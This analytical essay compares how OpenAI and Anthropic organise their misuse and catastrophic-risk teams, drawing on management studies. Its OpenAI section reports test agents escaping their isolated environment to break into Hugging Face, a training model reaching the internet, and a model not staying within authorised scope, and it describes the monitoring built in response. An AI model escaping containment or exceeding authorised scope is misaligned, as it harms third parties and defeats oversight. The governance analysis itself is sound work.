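# Where AI Developers and Governments Place the Analysis of Misuse and Catastrophic Risk

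## The work to be placed and the choices of where to put it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta build AI models that people use for ordinary purposes, such as drafting letters and writing software. A few users want the same models to help with fraud, hacking or worse. Misuse analysis is the study of how people use, or could use, AI models to do harm. It includes catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the disabling of vital infrastructure, though each law and company sets its own threshold. Governments do some of this work too, partly because they have secret knowledge about weapons and hostile states that companies lack.

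All of these organisations have to decide where to put their analysts. The decision determines which data the analysts can open and who reads their warnings. It also determines who pays them, which matters most when they report bad news.

### Three kinds of work

Threat intelligence is the investigation of real actors to learn who they are, what they did with the model, and what they may do next. An investigator might start from a cluster of odd accounts, read the logs, and try to connect the accounts through a shared payment card or similar phrasing. Most of this work relies on usage data, so it can begin only once a model has users, and privacy rules limit who may read the data. People who do it well tend to have learned how in fraud investigation, policing or intelligence.

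A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Developers usually run it before release, and it requires no users. The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, and someone who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. That may mean a virologist to judge whether a laboratory procedure would work, or a security engineer to build a practice network for the model to attack. Some developers tie the results to a capability threshold, a preset level of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards or a halt.

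Then somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Test results alone can't settle this. Two people can agree on every evaluation result and still disagree about the release, because one gives more weight to the model's benefits for honest users or has less faith in the safeguards. Whoever decides needs the findings of the investigators and the evaluators, some idea of the downsides of a delay, and the authority to impose one. That person probably cannot grade a virology protocol or read raw logs, and so depends on people who can.

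The three jobs also inform one another, so placing them far apart has a drawback. If investigators catch a group trying to automate phishing, evaluators know what to test next. If evaluators report that a model cannot write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and investigators then find a user using it to write one, the evaluation was wrong, and the person who relied on it should learn that quickly.

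### Where the analysts can sit

The examples use an invented company that sells four products, all running on one model: a chat assistant, a coding tool, an image generator, and an interface that lets other businesses connect their own software to the model.

A dedicated unit is a standing team with its own head and budget that analyzes only one class of risk. At the invented company, this could be a biosecurity unit of fifteen people whose head reports to the chief executive. OpenAI's Preparedness team is the best-known real attempt at something like this. A cross-cutting team draws people from several departments who keep their posts there, such as a lawyer, a security engineer and two product managers who meet every Tuesday to review the week's worst cases. Under product-line placement, the analysts who watch the coding tool report to the head of that tool. Under regional placement, a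 desk in Singapore handles everything in South-East Asia, from investment scams to weapons questions. The work can also go to an outside body, such as a government institute that gets the model for three weeks before release and reports what it found.

Management scholars have argued about the same choice for decades. Walker and Lorsch (1968) subtitled *Organizational choice* "product vs. function". Hax and Majluf (1979), in *Organization Design*, a technical report for the US Navy's research office, distinguish a functional form, which groups people by speciality, from a divisional form, which groups them by product, client or region. Dedicated units follow the functional form, while product-line and regional placement follow the divisional one. Hax and Majluf think the functional form produces better technical skill and gives specialists enough colleagues to build a career among, but moves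 decisions upwards because the specialities all meet only at the top. Division managers can decide more on their own, but the divisional form loses some expertise.

Division managers and functional managers also have different incentives. In a comparison that Hax and Majluf take from the management scholar Richard Vancil, firms judge division managers on profit, growth and return on investment, and functional managers on costs against a budget. Neither set of measures covers harm. But a late product directly hurts a division manager's results, so an analyst who reports to one seems worse placed to recommend a delay than an analyst who reports to a functional manager.

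Few organisations divide their work in only one way. A chart in the same report shows Du Pont's fibres business in 1956 divided first by function, then by product, and then by market and region. An AI company can likewise have a central unit for weapons risks and leave fraud to its product teams, so it may be a mistake to ask which single placement the company has chosen.

Hax and Majluf, following the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith, rank cross-cutting arrangements between departments from light to heavy: managers talk to each other; one department posts a liaison to another; a temporary task force forms; a permanent committee replaces it; a coordinating manager takes charge; and finally, in what they call a matrix, people answer to two bosses at once. They point out that even a permanent coordinating manager has far more responsibility than formal authority, and that a temporary one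 often works by persuasion and pressure. The Tuesday committee at the invented company also lacks authority, so the product manager can ship a feature even after the committee agrees that it is dangerous.

### Five questions for every placement

The organisation chart does not tell anyone whether an arrangement works. Five questions get closer.

1. What can the analysts see? They may have the logs of one product or of all of them, and they may get the model before release or only afterwards.
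2. How many steps lie between a warning and a decision? Every person who has to pass a warning on can soften it or sit on it.
3. Who appoints the analysts, pays them and can dissolve their team?
4. Can the analysts stop a release, or only advise somebody who can?
5. Does the knowledge survive a change of staff? Case files and written methods outlast a resignation, and one person's memory of which accounts belong together does not.

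Placements that do well on some of these questions tend to do worse on others. The outside institute does best on the third, since the company cannot abolish it, and badly on the first, since it sees only what the company chooses to show. Analysts inside a product team know their product in detail and report to someone who can change it, but that person also writes their appraisals. Risk managers' standard answer to this conflict is the three lines model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who monitor it and those who audit both.

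### Specialisation against integration

The best-known study of this problem is the 1967 article "Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations", by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard's business school. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management research, they gave questionnaires to senior executives at six industrial firms, interviewed them, and compared the firms' sales, production and research departments. Each department deals with its own part of the outside world: sales with the market, production with the technical and economic conditions of manufacture, and research with science. Their book of the same year, *Organization and environment* (Lawrence and Lorsch, 1967), covered the chemical, food and packaging industries.

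They measured differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the degree to which managers in different departments think and work differently. It covers the managers' goals, whether they focus on the short or the long term, whether they deal with colleagues formally or informally, and how formal the department's structure is. Integration is "the quality of the state of collaboration that exists among departments" whose efforts have to fit together. Both measures apply easily enough to AI companies. A threat investigator wants an account closed this afternoon, an evaluator plans around model releases, and a product manager plans by the quarter. Each time frame suits the job, but each of the three finds the other two frustrating.

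The two qualities pull against each other, because people who have grown different find it harder to agree. Yet the firms with the best economic results had managed both. They let their departments specialise and then spent heavily on connecting them. How much connecting they needed depended on how fast their industry moved, as a comparison of the most successful firms shows. Hax and Majluf reproduce it from Galbraith:

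| | Plastics | Food | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products, as a share of all products | 35% | 15% | 0% |
| Connecting devices beyond rules, hierarchy, shared goals and direct contact | Teams at three levels; a department for integration | Task forces; individual integrators | None |
| Integrators, relative to managers | 22% | 17% | 0% |

(Hax and Majluf give the period for the new products as ten years in one place and twenty in another, so the first row is reliable for little more than the ranking.) AI models change faster than plastics did, and on this evidence a developer with specialised risk teams should expect to pay many people whose whole job is to coordinate those teams.

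The evidence comes from only six firms, and nobody assigned them their structures, so the result is a correlation. A profitable firm can afford integrators, and its departments may get along because there is money for everybody. Performance can also affect structure. Managing Research Library's *contingency theory* describes how managers whose structure no longer suits their circumstances see performance fall and then reorganise. A survey taken at one moment will include some firms that are partway through this process. The table also lists only successful firms, so it shows how they differ between industries but not what unsuccessful firms did.

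Later readers disagree about what the finding was. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, reports that firms did best when their units differed as much as possible, provided that the mechanisms connecting them were neither strongly bureaucratic nor entirely loose. For Hax and Majluf, how much units should differ and how closely they should be connected depends on the environment, which fits the container firms better. Perrow also doubts that a new formal structure alone will produce the change managers want. His example is close to misuse analysis. If inspection procedures are failing, he would first find out where authority really lies, whether people are specialised enough and what the rules are, and he expects that even this will often not be enough.

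### What pooling gains and what it costs

Part of the tradeoff can be shown with arithmetic alone. Suppose one actor sends 6 suspicious requests to each of the invented company's four products, and each product team has set its alarm to go off at 20 from the same user. Each team sees only 6, so nobody reacts. An analyst who can add up the counts across products sees 24, which is enough to set off the alarm.

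A patient actor could send 19 requests to each product, 76 in all, without setting off an alarm. The product teams could lower their alarms to 6, but the alarms would then flag many students, novelists and security researchers. Pooling the products' records avoids this trade-off as long as the analyst can tell that the four users are one person. If the actor opened four accounts with nothing in common, the pooled table would show four people with 6 requests each.

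Suppose the company sends every alert to a central unit, which can review 200 a week, and 300 arrive. After ten weeks the backlog is 1,000, and a new alert at the end of the queue waits five weeks for review. If the unit instead picked 200 of each week's alerts at random, any serious alert would have a one in three chance of going unread. Someone on the coding tool's team could have dismissed a third of the backlog in an hour, because they have seen a university run its hacking course on the tool every autumn. The central reviewers don't know about the course, so the coursework looks to them like an attack.

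Galbraith described this kind of overload in general terms. *Hospital Organizational Structure and Information Processing* (Winasti, Berden and van Merode, 2023) applies his ideas to a Dutch hospital. It explains that staff handle ordinary cases by rule and pass exceptions up to a manager, which works until there are more exceptions than the manager can process. Galbraith offered four remedies. The company can add slack, here by hiring more reviewers. It can make tasks self-contained by giving each product team its own alerts again, which brings back the problem of the actor with 6 requests in four places. It can build lateral relations, for instance by lending the central unit an engineer from each product. Or it can improve how information is passed upwards. In the hospital study, if the wards report only how many beds are full, and not every patient's details, the people who coordinate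 them can check far more often. An AI company could similarly pool counts per user and leave the messages with the product teams until a total looks wrong. That would have been enough for this particular actor, but it would not help with someone who sends one request, to one product, that only a virologist would recognise as alarming.

### Why the record misleads

Most of what outsiders know about how such teams work internally comes from official inquiries, which governments open after disasters. An arrangement that worked for twenty years and broke down once therefore enters the record as a failure, and readers never learn how often the alternatives would have broken down in its place. Investigators also know from the start which warning was true, while the analysts had received it along with 299 others.

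Companies' own reports lean in the opposite direction, because a company chooses which of the misuse cases it caught to publish. Lawrence and Lorsch's sample was limited, but they could at least ask the same questions of firms that were doing well and firms that were not.

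## OpenAI: a dedicated team divided among others

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in October 2023 to find out whether its most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. By both accounts, the work continues under separate leads for different risks. The effect of the change is hard to judge because, also in 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked another company, and OpenAI halted training twice and dismissed three of its safety researchers.

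### Three teams in 2023

At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work by how advanced the models were. Safety Systems handled products already in use, such as ChatGPT. Preparedness covered the most capable models OpenAI was then building. Superalignment studied how to control future systems much smarter than any human. *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (MediaNama, 2023) lists Preparedness's subjects as persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and adapt without help.

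Most of this was capability evaluation, with some forecasting. OpenAI has continued to investigate real criminals and propagandists, and the argument about Preparedness doesn't concern that work. OpenAI's *Safety* news page includes a report from October 2026, more than two months after the alleged closure, on its disruption of "false front" operations.

The Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, made the development and release of models depend on the team's results. OpenAI was to score each model on four levels of risk in each of four categories: cybersecurity, the weapons threats, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was "high" or lower. The team sent its reports to a new Safety Advisory Group and to the company's leadership, whose decisions the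 board could veto.

On paper, the team was a strong dedicated unit. It analysed one class of risk, and a written rule allowed its scores to block a release. OpenAI's leadership could still reorganise it at any time.

### A team with changing heads

Superalignment was the first of the three teams that OpenAI dissolved. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and that OpenAI said it would integrate the group into its wider research. Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", the processing power that AI research needs, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's supply. His complaint matters for the later argument about independence because Superalignment was a separate team with well-known leaders and a public promise of resources, and by his account it still did not get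 enough.

OpenAI closed two more groups, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Preparedness outlasted them but did not keep a leader for long. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned its head, Aleksander Madry. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in 2025, and by then a company spokesperson was describing preparedness work as distributed. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run it. By then Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was also responsible for the tests for dangerous capabilities, so the 2023 division between current products and frontier models had already become less clear.

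If OpenAI divided the work among several teams in 2025 and appointed a head for it again in 2026, "the Preparedness team" could have meant either a group of people with one manager or a programme to which several teams contributed. Outsiders can't tell which without a staff list or a budget. This ambiguity makes the dispute of August 2026 less surprising than it looked at the time.

### The merger and the disputed closure

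On 10 July 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously head of alignment, the work of getting models to act as people intend, became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, under Glaese. Scandinaro's post survived the merger at least for the moment, since Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* mentions that the company still had a head of preparedness.

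In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shut the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its subject areas among senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated this without asking OpenAI for comment, which the outlet later admitted it should have done. On 18 August it added a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

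Nobody disputes that the three subjects have separate leads or that Jain supervises them, but there is disagreement over whether they still make up a team.

OpenAI's version is plausible, because a group can keep its staff, tests and working habits after its head leaves, and Jain can compare a finding about cyberattacks with one about self-improvement because she receives both. The other version is also plausible. The Next Web reported that Scandinaro had moved to a narrower subject, the implications of AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's reply named nobody who had taken over all of his old job. The head of a dedicated unit would handle no other class of risk, whereas Jain is also responsible for the safety of ordinary products. Even on OpenAI's account, the risk leads look more like specialists within a larger safety department than a dedicated unit.

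The Next Web's original article went further and placed the decision about a dangerous model with senior people inside the teams that ship the product, but OpenAI's reply doesn't support that. Leads who report to a head of safety rather than a product manager face less direct commercial pressure. But Jain reports to Glaese, who also runs research, so the analysts now share a boss with the people who build the models they assess.

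### Who decides

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. (The company also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under EU law, where Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice deals with the division of responsibility for risk.)

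The advisory group is a permanent cross-cutting team. It oversees the framework, but the people it advises hold the power to act. Hax and Majluf describe this same gap between responsibility and authority for coordinating managers.

The second version also uses capability thresholds. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

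Much depends on the word "sufficiently", which leaves the leadership to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

Suppose the cybersecurity lead concludes that a new model has reached Critical. The lead tells Jain, who tells Glaese. The advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the leadership accepts or rejects. The finding has then passed through two managers, one of whom also has research to deliver, and a committee before anyone with the final say acts on it. The warning could lose force without anyone behaving badly, if each of them asks for one more test.

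### A rewrite that has not turned up

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* attributes the decision to models approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had imagined in a document dating mostly from 2023.

The safety posts that OpenAI listed from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version of its framework, and none has turned up in news coverage. The old thresholds remained in use. On 5 November OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, "Critical" under its framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its safeguards from training to release and wrote that determinations may be reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group. That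 sounds like a looser role than overseeing the whole framework, though one "may" in a blog post is weak evidence that the rules have changed.

It is therefore too early to say whether the rewrite changes who decides. Guidelines that OpenAI issued on 29 September give some indication of its direction. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as treating safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and as working on a framework to codify its new practices. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI adopted the approach strictly, a model's builders would have to make the case that it was safe, and the analysts would no longer have to prove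 it dangerous to stop it. This could help the analysts more than a better position in the organisation, but it would depend on who judges the case.

### Chen's argument and the critics'

Chen wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. An evaluator who works with the researchers from the start can ask for a different training environment while the change is still easy to make, whereas one who first sees a model three weeks before its launch can do little more than recommend a delay.

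Critics of the merger, according to The Next Web, argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Its head depends on a research leader for staff and promotion. If one named team is responsible for judging whether a model is too dangerous, regulators, reporters and its own staff can later ask that team to account for its judgement. Splitting the judgement among several leads makes it possible for each to assess a part correctly while nobody assesses the combination.

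But a central team can also fail, as The Next Web concedes, when people file warnings with it and nobody acts on them.

Lawrence and Lorsch's study linked fast-moving industries to heavy spending on coordination, which supports Chen's description of the problem. It gives less support to his remedy, because the successful plastics firms kept their departments distinct and employed many people to connect them. A merger under one vice-president could produce the same result if the safety teams keep their own methods and time frames. It could also gradually erase those differences, and evaluators who start planning around the research schedule will find fewer reasons to interrupt it.

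If Chen is right, warnings should come earlier and safeguards should be in place sooner, but if the critics are right, OpenAI is likely to delay less when delay is expensive, as it was in 2026, when the company was preparing to list on the stock market.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, though The Next Web wrote that the breakout ran for months. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

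OpenAI took about a week after the attack to recognise its own part in it, and the victim went public first. The company did badly at getting a warning quickly to someone who could act. It had monitoring that might have caught the agents but was not running it on this model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

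The reorganisation can hardly explain the misjudgement. *Wired* reported the merger on 10 July and the attack began on the 11th, when the change in reporting lines had barely started and the model was already under test. By every account the Preparedness team still existed, and judging what a model can do was its speciality. The incident is therefore, if anything, evidence against the arrangement that had a head of preparedness. A defender of dedicated units could fairly reply that the team was no longer a proper test of the idea, because it had been through several heads in two years and OpenAI had called its work distributed since 2025.

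The rules also had a gap. OpenAI's strictest rule for development required it to minimise the risks of a model designated Critical while developing it. OpenAI first designated a model Critical in September, so the rule did not apply to the model that attacked Hugging Face. Applying the rule depended on estimating the model's abilities correctly, and OpenAI had got that estimate wrong.

A threat investigator who studies customers' accounts would not have anticipated this either, because the agents were not customers and no human had asked them to attack anyone. Detecting it required someone to monitor OpenAI's own tests while they ran.

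### Pauses, a designation and a shelved model

OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks. Automated classifiers now monitor a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to other automated systems, which examine the sequence of events. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

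Under the framework, an analyst who raises an alarm has to persuade a chain of people before anything stops, whereas under the monitoring rule, the activity should stop unless someone can show that the alarm was mistaken. If everyone meets the targets, at most an hour passes between a concern and a pause.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even an hour's warning would have been ample. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied, and a system built after a failure should catch that failure. A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training got past the network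 restrictions and reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI had promised Superalignment much more, 20% of the whole company's computing. Safety work inside the research organisation could evidently get resources after July, though after an attack on another company it might have been funded under almost any structure.

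The larger decisions of the year followed, and it is rarely clear who made them:

| Date (2026) | Decision | Who took it, as far as known |
|---|---|---|
| July | Safety teams to report to Glaese | Mark Chen announced it to staff |
| End of July | Separate leads for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement | OpenAI; no individual known |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity; pause of Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI; no individual known |
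| By 18 August | Two-week pause of reinforcement learning for models meant for release; largest planned run on hold | OpenAI; Pachocki and Glaese explained it to the press |
| 1 September | Astra designated Critical | OpenAI; no individual known |
| September | Halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI; no individual known |
| By 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI; no individual known |

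Under the framework, the leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards, presumably on the advisory group's recommendation. It is not public whether the group recommended each of these steps or the leadership overruled it on any of them.

The August decisions came just after the alleged closure, but the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI needed a separate Preparedness team. Some people think OpenAI removed the team responsible for restraint just before it needed restraint. Others conclude that the team was unnecessary, since OpenAI held back its most advanced model without it. Evaluators may well have started testing Astra in July, before any closure, and the Hugging Face incident would have pushed any management towards caution.

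Glaese's own remarks are better evidence for Chen's side. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said researchers whose training runs fell short of the new requirements would have to wait until the runs met them, however long that took. The head of an independent safety unit would have had to ask someone else to hold those researchers back, but Glaese manages the researchers too. The critics can point to the same fact, because whoever holds her post could also let the researchers proceed, and any delay counts against that person's own results.

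OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. Customers began to receive it two days later. The framework allowed this because a Critical designation requires safeguards but does not forbid release. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. The analysts' most serious finding did not stop the model's release, but it changed what the public version would do and who could use its other capabilities.

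The two later decisions disrupted OpenAI's plans more. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which draws on OpenAI's November account. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. An evaluation seems to have stopped a flagship release before the public could see any harm from it, the outcome Chen's critics should least expect. However, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that month and had just found another of its models on the internet without permission. A quiet year with a stock market listing ahead would be a harder test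 of whether a safety team inside research can still block a release.

### The dismissals of October

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had worked on monitoring OpenAI's models, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

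Their main concern was whether people would still be able to read models' reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check that text for signs of problems. The three had warned inside OpenAI that new model designs might make systems more capable and harder to check in this way. Korbak said publicly that the head of safety had called him in and told him the company no longer trusted him. The only reason he was given was his communication with METR, which he described as his job, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

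On 8 October the fired researchers published an open letter. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were discouraging open discussion and had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and they denied being the source of a press report about the new designs. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had dealt with outside parties in coordination with board members and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders, and honour its promise to host independent auditors. OpenAI has since begun a first phase of these embedded assessments, with METR among the assessors.

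OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the letter that preserving the ability to monitor models needed an industry-wide commitment, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

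According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s later reconstruction, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team suspected the three of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with that person to delete messages automatically. Either leaking or ordinary privacy habits could explain that setting. The researchers say that nobody has told them in writing what they mishandled. Outsiders can't determine who is right without the evidence OpenAI says it has. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, and expects the dismissals to discourage open speech whatever the truth is.

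A separate Preparedness unit probably would not have protected the three by itself, because the company's security staff ran the investigation and a company can also dismiss people in an independent unit. If they were innocent, it would have helped to have someone outside their line of management with the power to look at the evidence. They addressed their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, but the public reply came from the research leaders. OpenAI also lost knowledge when it dismissed them. METR's report preserves some of what they learned from the July incident, but not their sense of what to look for next.

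On 31 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and keep its model pause in place until independent oversight exists, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned the same autumn and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Press reports gave him various titles, but Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying he "led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch." According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 launches.

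Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than its organizational structure. He said the company sprints from one launch to the next and relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, more use of safety expertise from other fields, and new science to show, before anyone builds more capable models, that they will behave safely when nobody is watching. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down, which it had already done several times that year.

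Robinson and Chen both describe a fast pace of releases. Chen saw it as a reason to move safety staff closer to research so that they could keep up, while Robinson thought the company should slow down. If Robinson is right, the move will get safety warnings heard sooner, but the people who hear them will still be rushing to the next launch.

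## Anthropic: several specialised teams and one accountable officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides its misuse analysis by type of work. One team tests what the models can do, another investigates people who abuse them, and a third develops defences. A single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is accountable for whether the company follows its policy on catastrophic risk. This looks like the arrangement Lawrence and Lorsch found in successful firms, which had specialised departments and integrators to connect them, although the plastics firms they studied had roughly one integrator for every five managers and Anthropic's policy provides for one officer.

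### Who does what

The Frontier Red Team runs capability evaluations. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, by team member Heaton (2025), described small groups for biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy. Each group works out how a model could cause a catastrophe in its field, designs tests for the abilities this would take, and tries to predict when models will have them. Other members build and run the evaluations that Anthropic needs for its policy. The British AI institute also tests Claude models, and a US agency helped Anthropic build a classifier (a program that screens conversations) for nuclear questions.

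Heaton wrote that the team was "embedded inside both Anthropic's policy and research organizations." If its members reported to a manager in each, Hax and Majluf would call this a matrix, but Heaton doesn't say who reported to whom. Being in both is useful because the researchers have the unreleased models and know how they trained them, while the policy staff know officials who can explain which abilities would matter to an attacker.

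The Threat Intelligence team investigates real misuse. According to its public page, *Threat Intelligence*, its leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available information. Investigators work out what an actor was doing and, where they can, who it was. They ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. They also share some findings with governments and the public.

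The team works inside Safeguards, which maintains the rules for users and builds the protections around released models. Safeguards Research works closely with Safeguards. Anthropic introduced this research team in 2025 and named ten members, including its leader, Mrinank Sharma. They studied how to make models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and how to monitor misuse by people and misbehaviour by models. They expected that working next to the people who run the defences would quickly show them whether their ideas worked.

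So investigators who find a fraud case or a new jailbreak can report it fairly directly to someone who can fix the defences. The Frontier Red Team is in a different part of the company, so if an investigator discovers that a model can do something the evaluators thought it couldn't, the finding has to be passed between departments.

### What the officer can decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, assigns the duties. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources, receives reports of policy violations, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

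Much of the analysis reaches the officer in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and outsiders usually comment too. The report and the comments go to the officer and the chief executive, who together decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release. They have to send the report, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have approved it. The trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

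That is a shorter route than the one at OpenAI, where a finding passes through two managers and an advisory committee. The officer also shares in the final decision, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive, and it doesn't protect the officer from removal. The officer may also hold another job. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported after the policy's 2024 revision that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, had taken the role. If he still holds both posts, the person who approves a model on safety grounds also has a large stake in the research behind it, much like Glaese at OpenAI.

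Several provisions limit how much depends on one person. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these complaints must not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so colleagues could notice if an analyst's warning had been left out. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

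The officer has less to enforce than before. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. On paper, an evaluator who found that a model had reached that level could stop the company. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

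Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It may pause in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

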